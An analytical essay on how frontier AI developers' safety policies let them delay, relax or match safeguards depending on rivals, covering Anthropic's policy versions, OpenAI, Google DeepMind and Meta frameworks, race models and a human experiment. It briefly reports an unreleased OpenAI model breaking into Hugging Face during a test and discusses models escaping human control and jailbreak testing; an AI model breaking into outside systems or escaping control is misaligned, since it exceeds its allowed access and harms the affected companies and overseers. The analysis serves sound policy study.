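In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it has done at least as well. If a rival has a markedly better safeguard, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it,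 provided that doing so is no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, but it won't necessarily delay development to do so.

| Version | In force from | Promise to hold back | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if one rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
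| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals are careful |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No general promise, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause | As in 3.0 |

In Granovetter's terms, no number of merely careless rivals could release Anthropic from its promise under version 1.0. Under version 2.0 one was enough, and under version 3.0 Anthropic can go ahead before anyone else does. The appendix does not cover the situation Anthropic says it expects, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. It also calls for evidence about competitors' private work that Anthropic admits it will often lack. A promise to match careful rivals can help developers who would all hold back if they trusted one another. But if every developer copied Anthropic's promise, each would wait for proof that the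 others were already safe, and none would have to hold back first.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Readers had found the text unclear, and Anthropic described the addition as a clarification. Pioneer, under similar criticism, withdrew its dismissals within weeks, but Anthropic's new sentence did not restore any obligation. Version 3.2, of 29 April, is more substantial because it lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

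### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said in its announcement that three things together had made the old policy unworkable. The first was the thresholds, which it had expected to serve as warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing is weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

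In Oliver's scheme this is functional pressure, a doubt about whether the practice works. That doubt alone is a poor reason to drop a pause. When Anthropic could not tell in 2025 whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and found the cost reasonable. Uncertainty became a problem for the policy because the next level of safeguards looked unaffordable.

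That was another of Anthropic's reasons, and it is also functional. The company doubted that any single developer could build the safeguards that later levels would need. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". However, most of the security that version 3.0 moved into its recommendations is SL4, one step lower. Karnofsky sees no plausible path even to protection against state-backed thieves in the time he expects to have, unless Anthropic pauses, perhaps for years, or restricts its models so tightly that the effect is similar. The claim may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against.

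The remaining reason is political in the everyday sense, though Oliver's scheme classes it as social pressure, a change in the rules and values around the organization. Anthropic had hoped that governments would take over as the dangers became plain. By 2026 it saw a climate that favored competitiveness and growth, with little federal interest in safety. Karnofsky says this was not new by then, so it explains why the policy was weak better than it explains when it was rewritten.

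In the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change. If one company paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is Oliver's political pressure to innovate, and the developer who tests alone in the two-company example faces the same problem. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead at the time.

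Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, gives a different main reason. He says the revision was meant to correct design flaws. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a ruinous pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He also thinks the old goals misdirected effort. Blocking jailbreaks for biological weapons was hard but possible, and many departments cooperated on it because of the policy. The higher levels looked out of reach, so there was little urgency about meeting them. He expects more from the Roadmap because its goals are achievable.

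The argument about distorted findings is strong, and the case of Opus 4.6 partly confirms it, because the model had come close to a threshold when Anthropic judged that it had not crossed it. But the distortion came from the company's commercial interest as much as from the rule. Version 3.0 makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, which should make its reports more honest, but also easier to release the model afterwards. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence of crossing a threshold and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one. It replies that no well-established organization does such reviews. Williams and Freund answer that a firm commitment to use outside reviewers would help to create them.

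Karnofsky's view of the race also differs from the policy's, which calls it a collective action problem. He thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he does not see better coordination as a main purpose of policies like this one. If he is right, publishing evidence of good safeguards will not persuade those companies to hold back, and the appendix will seldom apply.

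The order of events somewhat supports the functional explanation. Staff were discussing a replacement as early as January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, and Karnofsky began to push for one the next month. Both happened before the company put ASL-3 into practice, and a year before the rewrite. Loss of memory, one of Oliver's social factors, explains little. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, but he had helped to invent them, and others who had worked on the early policy were still there.

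### People who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early and openly, but that it still broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. He also says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

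Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, asked Anthropic when it had decided that its commitments held only in a favorable environment. He accused the company and its staff of using a firmer reading of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas accepted part of this, replying that much of the text of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they proved. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He doubted that the policy had weakened regulation.

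Thomas's admission is better evidence than Habryka's recollections of private conversations, because it goes against his employer's interest. Hubinger conceded less. He maintains that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, and never said that Anthropic would not move them. It is harder to establish how many people took a job or withheld criticism because of the promise. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples, and nobody appears to have collected them. A careful reader of version 2.0 could have found the escape clause, but Williams and Freund note that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

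They have mixed views of the update. They disliked it at first, mainly because without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have required a sacrifice. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk while defending the release would cause the same alarm. They came to view the update more favorably after comparing three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause later, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they prefer. Their comparison leaves out some intermediate options, including two they recommend elsewhere in the piece: minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before releasing models above a set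 capability.

Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own promises without adding any transparency. That would be safety in numbers, as with job cuts in Japan, except that the most admired Japanese companies were among the last to cut jobs, while here a company known for its caution has given others the excuse. Chris Painter of METR raised a separate concern that, without a threshold that can halt development, danger might rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

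These critics objected that Anthropic had broken its word, but hardly any of them asked it to pause. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its word if that meant a pause that made no sense. Habryka would like the company to stop scaling, but thinks the policy would be the wrong reason to stop. By the definition of a norm used here, the field expected developers to honor their commitments but had not come to expect a developer to stop alone, so the events of February 2026 could erode only the expectation that developers honor their commitments. That expectation did suffer, and Mowshowitz now reads every new commitment from Anthropic as a statement of intent.

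### Calvin and Amodei, October 2026

The argument resumed eight months later, on 19 October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic's response to complaints about a federal AI bill it had drafted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the nine actions that Calvin held against the company, including its spending on computing power and on speeding up AI research. Two of the nine concern its safety policy. Calvin objected that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker Frontier Compliance Framework with nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Anthropic wrote the framework to meet its legal obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

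Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied at length two days later. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the draft bill, but defended both policy documents, saying the company needed flexibility. Most of his reply was about what he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. He wrote that this works far better if the company doing it "is at the frontier". He then gave his own list of nine decisions from the past year that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included support for California's safety law, strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Anthropic, and its clash with the Defense Department.

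The example closest to a pause concerns Mythos, a class of powerful models that Anthropic first had in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use these models until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Amodei estimated that the wait had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic therefore began to hold back a model in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, and did so because of a danger that its policy hardly covered. Cyberattacks had never been a formal risk category, and version 3.0 had removed the references to them. This is the reverse of decoupling, since Anthropic showed more restraint than its written rules clearly required.

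The evidence is limited because it comes from Amodei himself, who acknowledged that a sceptic could find other motives for each decision on his list. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the reply, thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of those decisions. The delay also applied only to general release, while the old promise had covered training too.

Amodei's strategy also limits how much restraint Anthropic can show. If the company can influence others only from the frontier, a safeguard that makes it fall behind would also end that influence, so it can wait only as long as its lead lasts. The Mythos delay fitted within that lead. Calvin's objection to version 3.0 matters most when a safeguard would take longer to build than the lead lasts. In that case, the policy no longer requires Anthropic to wait unless its rivals are being careful too.

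## Clauses that let a developer match a less careful rival

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if even one rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In 2025 other developers wrote similar clauses into their own frameworks. A developer that drops a safeguard because a competitor has none would ordinarily be accused of breaking its promise, but under such a clause it has kept its promise, and critics must instead dispute its judgement of the competitor. It became safe for Japanese companies to cut staff only after many others had done so, whereas these clauses can excuse a developer when a single rival lacks equivalent safeguards.

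### The wording at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had no such clause. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added one in April 2025. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

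If another frontier developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that type of danger. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim, a condition that Anthropic's version lacked.

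Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when the framework appeared. Its conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. An internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Another passage lets rivals' conduct partly influence OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions. When the internal group judges whether a planned release has sufficient safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known of their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore make a borderline release look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

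In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). The company removed this broad condition in September. It still said that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and that it might lower the security level for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security.

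Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds. Under its framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical level only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, Meta's may never count as critical, so Meta would not need to lower its safety requirements or announce a change. Taken literally, the definition would let two equally dangerous models both stay below the threshold because the other exists. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biological weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't change the baseline.

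At least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks in October 2025 compared their risks with competitors', explicitly or by implication. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon used vaguer wording.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. These rules include no clause about rivals. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it until further safeguards bring the risk down. But OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's clause about rivals stayed in force. OpenAI could no longer use the clause to release a model that the new rules prohibit, though the company itself decides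 which risks are acceptable.

In August OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra seemed to be near the Critical level for cyberattacks. The rewrite followed OpenAI's own accident, not a rival's conduct, and it brought more expensive safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power required, became mandatory for the most capable training runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.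 It is unclear whether the clause that lets OpenAI match a less careful rival will survive. If rivals went without such monitoring, a company would especially want to reduce an expense this large.

### The argument from marginal risk

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. They reason from the total danger to the world, whoever causes it. Suppose a rival has released a poorly guarded model that can help build a weapon. An attacker refused by a careful developer's model can turn to the rival's, so the refusal changes which model the attacker uses without preventing the attack. The safeguard still costs money, delays releases and blocks some legitimate requests. On this reasoning, the careful developer could drop it without making the world less safe, and put the savings into measures that do reduce risk. Williams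 and colleagues add that dropping it would also remove a competitive disadvantage, though no company gives that reason in its framework.

This reasoning is rare in other industries. European transport regulators require that a new system be no more dangerous than existing ones. An aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its standards because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. The closest precedent that Williams and colleagues found is in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already hold may add little risk. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, and a regulator can limit how many there are.

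Whether the total risk really stays the same depends on how the two models' risks combine. Say that one developer has a 1% chance of enabling a disaster and a laxer rival has a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance that both developers avoid it:

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 4.96%

If the careful developer drops to the rival's standard, the chance rises to 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, which is more than 50% higher than before. But if every attacker would use the laxer model, the total stays at 4%. The table also includes a case in which the developer follows OpenAI's condition and stays somewhat safer than its rival, at 3%. Its last row assumes that the two descriptions of the attackers are equally likely to be right.

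| How the risks combine | Careful developer stays at 1% | Drops to 3% | Drops to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.96% | 6.88% | 7.84% |
| Every attacker uses the laxer model | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Even chance of either | 4.48% | 5.44% | 5.92% |

A developer that thinks attackers are as likely as not to switch to a rival's model would still raise the expected risk by nearly a third if it matched that rival. To justify matching, it needs to be almost certain that its safeguards only send attackers to the rival.

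### When the argument fails

That certainty is hard to get even for deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model has the weakest safeguards. An attacker may try a famous model first and give up if it refuses. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a chatbot may struggle with a model they must install and run themselves. Attackers may also achieve more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone, so a second unguarded model can add to the danger even if everybody already has the first.

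The argument is weaker still for accidents, because nobody chooses a model for its tendency to cause them. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or helps a suicidal person plan a suicide harms its own users, and a second chatbot with the same fault harms a different group. The risk that a model escapes human control also grows with each developer that runs it. If two developers each run a 1% risk, the combined risk is almost 2%, or more if the escaped models help each other. These risks fit the top row of the table much better than the row below it.

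The developer must also establish that its rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Developers struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with its biological threshold in 2025. Rivals may publicly exaggerate their models' abilities, and they keep some safeguards secret. An outsider who only uses a model also can't see precautions that its developer took before release.

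Mistakes of this kind could lower standards even if no careless developer existed. Suppose two companies have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, but each can see only 80% of the other's. Company A sees a score of 8 and lowers its own to 9. Company B now sees 80% of 9, or 7.2, and lowers its own to 8. A then sees 6.4 and can go down to 7. At every step, both believe they have met OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the rival. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation should prevent this if companies let each other check their safeguards. Developers have begun to do so on a small scale, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models.

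Even with accurate information, standards could fall quickly or slowly. They could fall quickly if several developers have these clauses, since one defector would release them all at once. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the standard. In a slow fall, each company adds an amount of risk that it reasonably considers small. Suppose four careful developers each carry an independent risk of 1% and a fifth carries 4%. The combined risk is 7.8%. If the four match the fifth one after another, it rises to 10.6%, 13.3%, 15.9% and 18.5%. Each decision adds less than three percentage points, but together they more than double the combined risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

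These are predictions, and no developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. The clauses also have a benefit, because a company that can openly relax one requirement has less reason to abandon its whole policy or hide what it is doing. However, Anthropic's clause did not have that effect, since the company withdrew its promise before any rival had triggered the exception.

The marginal-risk argument is most convincing for security against theft. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities, a thief gains little by stealing another, and its owner could reasonably guard it less. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to allow this comparison with freely downloadable models when a company sets its security measures, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for safeguards against misuse and accidents. Google DeepMind's sentence about security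 levels is close to this defensible use of the argument, though it covers publicly available models generally, not only downloadable ones. OpenAI's clause is much broader, since it applies to every kind of safeguard and a model that the rival has developed but not released can trigger it.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential game-theory model of when competitors give up safety for speed. In it, teams race to build a powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.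 If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Victory would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while defeat is worth s(1 − e). It will accept defeat as long as

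s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its margin is larger than e. With a margin of 0.2 over a completely hostile rival (e = 1), the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If e were 0.4 instead, the chance would fall to 50%.

Adding teams tends to shrink the leader's margin. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in these examples because teams that know the race is close cut safety further. To trust each other, developers need information about safeguards instead. A developer that wants to invoke a clause about rivals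 must investigate both rivals' capabilities and their safeguards.

The Chicago model of a race to artificial general intelligence, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, also assumes an enormous reward for being first. In the model, a catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. According to UChicago News, firms may therefore keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect them and they might as well try to win. The model also shows that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down too. A clause that lets the firm match a less careful rival weakens this commitment, because competitors know that the firm may speed up if they do.

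The clause could still restrain rivals if they feared how the developer would respond. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises with penalties attached. In each round of a race, a developer either pays for safety and moves at speed 1 or skips it and moves faster. The winner takes a large prize but may lose everything in a setback, with a probability that depends on how often it skipped safety. Over time, the simulated developers copy the most successful members of their population.

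If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk that consistently unsafe development causes a setback. Below 33%, everyone does better with unsafe development. Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Between those limits, they would all do better by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. In general, the limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development.

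Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to be safe. If a developer broke its promise, its partner or an outside institution could slow it down, for example from 1.5 to 0.5. A developer that had promised nothing faced no penalty. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy under partner enforcement was to be safe with anyone who also promised, to be unsafe with anyone who refused, and to punish cheats. When punishing hurt the punisher too much, some developers promised safety and cheated. The strategy's first two parts resemble OpenAI's clause, but the AI companies lack the punishment. A developer that weakens its own safeguards does little to slow a careless rival, and it may add to the danger for everyone.

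Han and colleagues also found that voluntary promises worked better than punishing all unsafe development, which discouraged useful risks in the lowest range. This finding depends on who bears the loss. In their model, the winner loses its prize after a setback but nobody outside the race is harmed, so a 30% risk can be acceptable. If the setback were a pandemic, the public's losses would also count, and far less risk would be worth allowing.

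### An experiment with real players

The models are built on the assumption that people respond sensibly to incentives, and until recently there was little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Both players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

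In each round, both players received 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

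The stakes differed greatly between groups. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Participants still chose Unsafe often in every group. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected a separate test of each person's appetite for risk to predict how that person played, but it did not.

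The rival's behavior was a much stronger predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of Unsafe were slightly higher with a larger lead.

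Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that came before it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one. Still, it suggests that competitors will match each other's carelessness even without written permission. If so, the main effect of a clause about rivals may be to make matching respectable rather than to cause it. The conditions in OpenAI's clause would then be valuable because they require an explanation for matching that might otherwise happen quietly.

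The players had an advantage over AI developers because they always knew what their opponent had done. They also risked only their own losses, so they never had to weigh a prize against harm to others. Real developers can harm others, which could make them more careful than the players, or less careful if they ignore that harm.

### Customers, reputation and liability

In both Armstrong's and Han's models, whoever finishes first wins the prize. Han and colleagues recognise that this assumption would not suit vaccines, whose developers earn nothing until regulators approve the product and people trust it. They think most AI developers can release their product and collect the profit. This view leaves out customers who want reliable systems and avoid companies with a bad record.

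Even modest penalties of this kind could change the outcome. In the earlier two-company example, a company that launched at once scored 4 if its rival tested and 2 if its rival also launched, while a company that tested scored 3 or 1. Suppose these scores are profits, and a company that launches without testing loses 1.5 to lawsuits and lost customers. Launching then earns only 2.5 or 0.5, so testing pays better whatever the rival does. Each company can test without having to trust the other, so neither needs a clause that lets it match a less careful rival.

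Williams and colleagues expect some reward for caution, because a reputation for safety may help a company attract customers, partners and talented staff. A bank may pay extra for a system that has passed demanding tests, but a biologist may go elsewhere if the system refuses harmless questions. Dario Amodei has complained that competitors use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, which suggests that caution can lose business too. Reputation is also a weak defence against a gradual decline in safety, because the public is less likely to notice many small reductions than one dramatic one.

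Courts may reject the marginal-risk argument. Williams and colleagues compare it to a worker exposed to asbestos at five different mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill without it. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise each could escape liability by blaming the others. An AI developer that had removed an existing safeguard would have a particularly weak defense, since it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. If OpenAI used its clause, the public announcement it has promised would give plaintiffs evidence that the danger was foreseeable. The company therefore has a legal reason not to use the clause, but also a reason to prefer the less public option of counting rivals' models as part of the baseline risk.

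## Testing and reporting before release

One of the industry's earliest safety promises also depends on how a developer's models compare with its rivals'. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other leading companies agreed with the White House to test new models for danger and publish the results, but only for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If a rival has already released a more powerful model, a developer can argue that it doesn't have to publish a report.

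### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight promises. For every major release covered by the commitments, the companies would have their own staff and outside experts red-team the model, or attack it to find dangerous behavior. They would test for risks from biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The companies would then publish a report with the safety evaluations, the red-teaming results and the model's significant limitations. They intended to keep these promises until regulations addressed much the same issues.

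The July 2023 commitments set no deadline for the report and left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant July 2023, every major model better than GPT-4 needs a report, and nearly every serious release now meets that standard. If it meant the day of release, only a model better than every other model on the market needs one.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that do apply to a company in second place, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. Elon Musk's company xAI signed, although it had not joined the White House promises. The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain the role of outsiders,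 such as governments, in the assessment. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Again, the commitments set no deadline for publication and no minimum time for testing.

### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House promise covered it on either reading. Google published no model card at the time and, according to the newsletter Transformer, did not mention safety in its announcement. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card. Google published a six-page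 card on 16 April and a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access.

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported. The company explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. Its defence depended on counting the model the public had been using since March as a preview rather than a release.

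Sixty British lawmakers rejected that view in August and accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the model's testers had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In April, it had not answered Fortune's question about the institute's involvement.

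OpenAI published no safety report when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, and it had covered those two in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson, when asked about OpenAI's policy, pointed to the company's 2023 wording about models more powerful than the current frontier. OpenAI was therefore taking "current" to mean the day of release.

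SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security faults, gave GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o the same instructions for a financial-advice chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Such faults are a problem for businesses but not catastrophic, so they do not refute OpenAI's argument. But OpenAI was marketing GPT-4.1 as a successor to GPT-4o, and customers who switched had no safety report to consult. When the model later reached ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on jailbreak attempts written by people and 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but he wanted the company to be clearer about "having backed off this previous commitment".

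xAI's lapse was plainer. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 10 July 2025 that Grok 4 was out without a model card. A week later the company had not answered Fortune's questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, relates. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

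xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the model's release. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 had scored between 60 and 71% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI had installed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. However, the card describes the products available in August, so a reader cannot tell which protections users had in July. A late report may describe a safer product than the one people had been using. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, adds that xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse to the model's system prompt only in late August.

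OpenAI had also published the card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin. Four well-known developers had fallen short within about half a year. Nolan and Kahn quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who blamed growing pressure to be first and thought standards were falling across the industry. The US government had also just changed its stance, and Vice President JD Vance was telling a summit in Paris to put growth before safety. Oliver's list includes both factors, the first as pressure to innovate and the second as changing institutional values. They arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

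### Reports of shorter testing

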